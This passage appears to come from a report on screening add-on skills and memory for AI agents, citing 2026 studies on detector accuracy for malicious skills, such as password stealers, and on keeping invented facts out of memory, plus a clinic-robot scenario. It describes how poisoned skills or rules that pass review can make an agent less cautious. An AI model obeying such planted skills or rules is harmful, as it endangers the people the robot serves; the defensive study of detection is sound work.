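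Public collections also include malicious skills, such as ones that steal passwords. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a scanner from Cisco caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. At those rates, scanning 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, would produce about 91 correct alarms and 5,445 false ones.

Reducing false alarms tends to let more malicious skills through. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on skills from sources they hadn't encountered before. A classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, while a Cisco scanner with different settings caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that raises fewer false alarms when catching 99% of malicious skills, though its false alarms also rise sharply on skills from unfamiliar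 sources.

Screening for unintentional errors has had mixed success. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses a self-consistency check to keep invented facts out of memory. With one model, the check cut contamination by 31.8% and 26.6% on two sets of real conversations, so most of the contamination remained. The check also tended to reject true facts that the conversation only implied.

False alarms may be manageable for the library. If the clinic offers 40 skills and the scanner flags 55% of the harmless ones, a technician has about 22 to read. But the technician, like the screening model, could approve a bad rule that looks like sensible policy, or notes that are harmless individually but together make the robot less cautious. The library would also need to test the skills together on a copy of its own robot, because the clinic's tests can't show how a different robot will use them.
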